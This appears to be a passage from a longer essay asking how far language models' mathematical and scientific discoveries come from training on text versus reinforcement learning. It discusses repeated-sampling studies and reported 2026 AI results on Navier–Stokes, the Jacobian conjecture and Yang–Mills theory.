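The most direct way to separate the contribution of training on text from that of reinforcement learning is to compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. Each gets k attempts at every problem, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. A model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of succeeding at least once. If p is 1%, 256 attempts give it a 92% chance. If the base model, given enough attempts, solves every problem that the reinforcement-trained model solves, then training on text had already supplied the ability, and reinforcement learning only made it more reliable.

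Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The reinforcement-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts each, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the Minerva mathematics problems than its reinforcement-trained version. The table shows which problems from a school competition (AIME 2024) and a broader test (MATH500) a 7-billion-parameter model solved before and after this training, given many attempts.

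| Solved by | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 19 | 462 |
| Base model only | 4 | 18 |
| Reinforcement-trained model only | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

Reinforcement learning can reduce the range of problems a model can solve because it strengthens whatever already works. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training might raise the first figure to 90% and lower the second to zero. The average score on one attempt would rise from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only the first.

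Yue and colleagues also found that a model could exceed the abilities of its base model by learning to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Training a model to predict text can therefore give it new abilities when the text demonstrates them.

### Lucky answers and longer training

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if the answer is right and another model judges the reasoning correct. On this measure, a reinforcement-trained model with 32 billion parameters still scored higher than its base model on two years of AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

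Lucky guesses can't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 grade-school problems it found hardest but still solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is a much more serious problem with AIME, where the models fail more often.

*ProRL* (2025) argues that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. It trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other subjects. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt, and the gains were largest on tasks the starting model did worst on. However, the starting model had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with training on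 human text.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that alter strings of letters, so that a model couldn't have seen them before. The model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then helped it combine more than two. Training it to predict correct written solutions to the same kind of problem did not have this effect. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a general way of combining what it has learned. In the experiments on joining facts, models trained only by prediction often failed at this step.

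Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) largely reconcile these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, which let them control what each stage of training contained. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve within 128 attempts only when the problems lay just beyond its existing ability. After reinforcement learning, a model could transfer a method to a new kind of setting only if it had seen at least a little of that setting in pretraining.

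The base models in these experiments don't cleanly test learning from human writing either. Qwen2.5, the model family that Yue and colleagues mainly used, was pretrained partly on text generated by earlier tuned models. Some of the ability that seems to come from human text may have come from those models' reinforcement learning.

### Search with a fixed model

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, comes closer to isolating what prediction contributes to a real discovery. A language model wrote many versions of part of a short program, another program scored them, and the best went back to the model as examples. The model's weights never changed during the search. One of the resulting programs built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, while the largest previously known set had 496.

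Here, predictive training enabled the model to make sensible guesses, and a search of around a million samples found the rare improvements. People had chosen the problem and written both the scoring program and the frame of the program to be improved. A base model's knowledge can therefore lead to a new result without reinforcement learning on the problem, provided there is a reliable way to recognise progress.

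OpenAI's researchers credit later gains in mathematics to other methods. In 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who attributed the result to advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more computing time for each problem. His explanation covers what the developers changed, but without a comparison against the base model, we can't tell how much the model already owed to text.

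### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow governed by them could reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an unreleased model had found a case in which it does, with the fluid starting at rest and a smooth outside force acting on it.

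OpenAI's staff did much more than pose the question. After hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, they assigned groups of agents (copies of the model that could run code and send messages) to all the open ones. They told some groups to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to other agents and moved them to Navier–Stokes. They also used a second program to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

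The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work alone used some 130 billion tokens. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, so the proof might use an idea from the literature that they found there and that the model had not learned in pretraining.

A dispute over unpublished work makes the credit even harder to assign. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex for part of the work. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer, though he said he was making no accusation. OpenAI denies that its staff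 or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly.

The proof is probably correct. It came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that the 166-page manuscript had taught them very little.

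### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. These seem to have involved much less human work and computing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function, for which people edited the write-up. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work.

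If the claim is right, large-scale search and human steering during the work contributed little to these results. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed a great deal, because the ability to reason usefully for three hours has to come from training.

OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the 372 families are about 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases in another 27%. The company has not published the failures. It is also unclear whether people chose all the problems. Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the very specialised questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI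 did not respond when a magazine asked about this.

Results would be easier to interpret if researchers fixed a list of open problems in advance. Failures would then count as well as successes, and researchers could give the same problems to a base model and its reinforcement-trained version.

By late November, OpenAI's manuscripts were far from fully checked. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The company had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day of release because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and had revised 14 others. Sutherland expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable. A Lean check covers only the statement written in the code. Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had yet confirmed that those statements match the original problems.

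Even a correct proof can owe more to recent human work than its first description suggests. In August, OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Some of the credit for those two therefore belongs to particular mathematicians rather than to the model's training, though the results are no less true.

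### Counterexamples and human routes

In July 2026, Alpöge reported a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after working with Claude Fable 5. It shows how checking a result can be separated from finding it. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to a new one by polynomial formulas. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original.

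A computer can verify a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place, which no reversible map allows. Neither step requires trust in the model. But these checks can't show how much of the discovery came from Alpöge, the model's training or repeated attempts. Uzunoglu and colleagues cautiously write that frontier models "contributed to" the counterexample.

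The division of labour is clearer in Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. They announced a proof on 20 November. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand. On 25 November, the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team was known to have confirmed that the proof's Lean code correctly states the hypothesis. An earlier report in the same newspaper had said that specialists had certified the proof, so its status was still uncertain.

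OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, shows especially clearly how an AI discovery can depend on earlier writing. A committee of five physicists convened by the company judged that its model had proved that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, which the model has not solved.

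### Why mathematics is a special case

These theorems were absent from human writing only in the first of the four grades, because they follow from axioms that textbooks state. An untrained program could eventually find any provable theorem by checking every possible proof in order of length, but this would take far too long to be useful. Training on text helps by making promising steps more probable, and the model doesn't need further evidence about the world.

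The limits on evidence that matter in other fields therefore hardly apply to mathematics. A mathematician or a model can settle a provable conjecture by reasoning alone, which wouldn't be enough to establish what caused the port town's headaches.

Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A proof checker can grade any number of attempts, so a developer can reward correct ones even if no human has solved the problem. Checking a proposed cause of headaches, by contrast, requires new observations. The results weaken Misra's and Wolf's view that language models are confined to what people already know, but they are poor evidence that a model can infer an unstated fact about the world.

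### Discoveries that need a laboratory

Google's co-scientist, described in *Nature* in 2026, is a better test of empirical discovery. It consists of several agents built on a language model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes these agents as generating, debating, ranking and refining biomedical hypotheses. Much of the system's output therefore depends on repeated criticism and selection as well as on what the model learned from text.

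In the system's best-known test, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. They had already found in the laboratory, but not published, that the DNA takes tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, and that the tail determines which species it can enter. The system ranked this explanation first. *New Scientist* later pointed out that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by the same team, which had described the DNA taking viral tails. The system still had to make a new inference, but a small one, and its guess was convincing only because of the laboratory work.

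The question that Buckmaster raised about his Codex sessions can arise in laboratory science too. Suppose a laboratory discusses its unpublished results on an enzyme with a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer later announces that a newer model has discovered what the enzyme does. If the laboratory's findings reached the newer model, its input already contained the discovery, even though no one had published it. The conversations alone wouldn't prove that the findings reached the model. But to count the case as a discovery from public text, the developer would need to show that neither the model's training data nor its prompts contained them.

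Machines can also make empirical discoveries without learning from text. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that he and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory equipment and revised each hypothesis's probability. Its discoveries depended on new measurements, not on anything people had written about the answer.

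### What remains for prediction alone

The strongest of these cases show that a system built around a language model can find and help establish results that no author had stated, but they don't show that next-token training alone was enough. The repeated-sampling experiments suggest that the base model often already has much of the ability, but they used problems far easier than Navier–Stokes, and reinforcement learning sometimes extended what a model could do.

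For OpenAI's results, the obvious test would be to give the base version of the same model the same problems and tools, allow as many attempts as the budget permits, and check the proofs with Lean. Only OpenAI can run this test while the model remains unreleased. If the base model eventually found the proofs, reinforcement learning would have saved computing time without supplying anything essential. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a base model might be able to produce each step and still rarely write a long argument without a mistake.

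Even if a model succeeded, the facts it discovered would be ones that the texts already entail. Researchers would still need a capable model trained only on text from before a historical cutoff date to test whether prediction can reveal a pattern like the difference between the two pumps.
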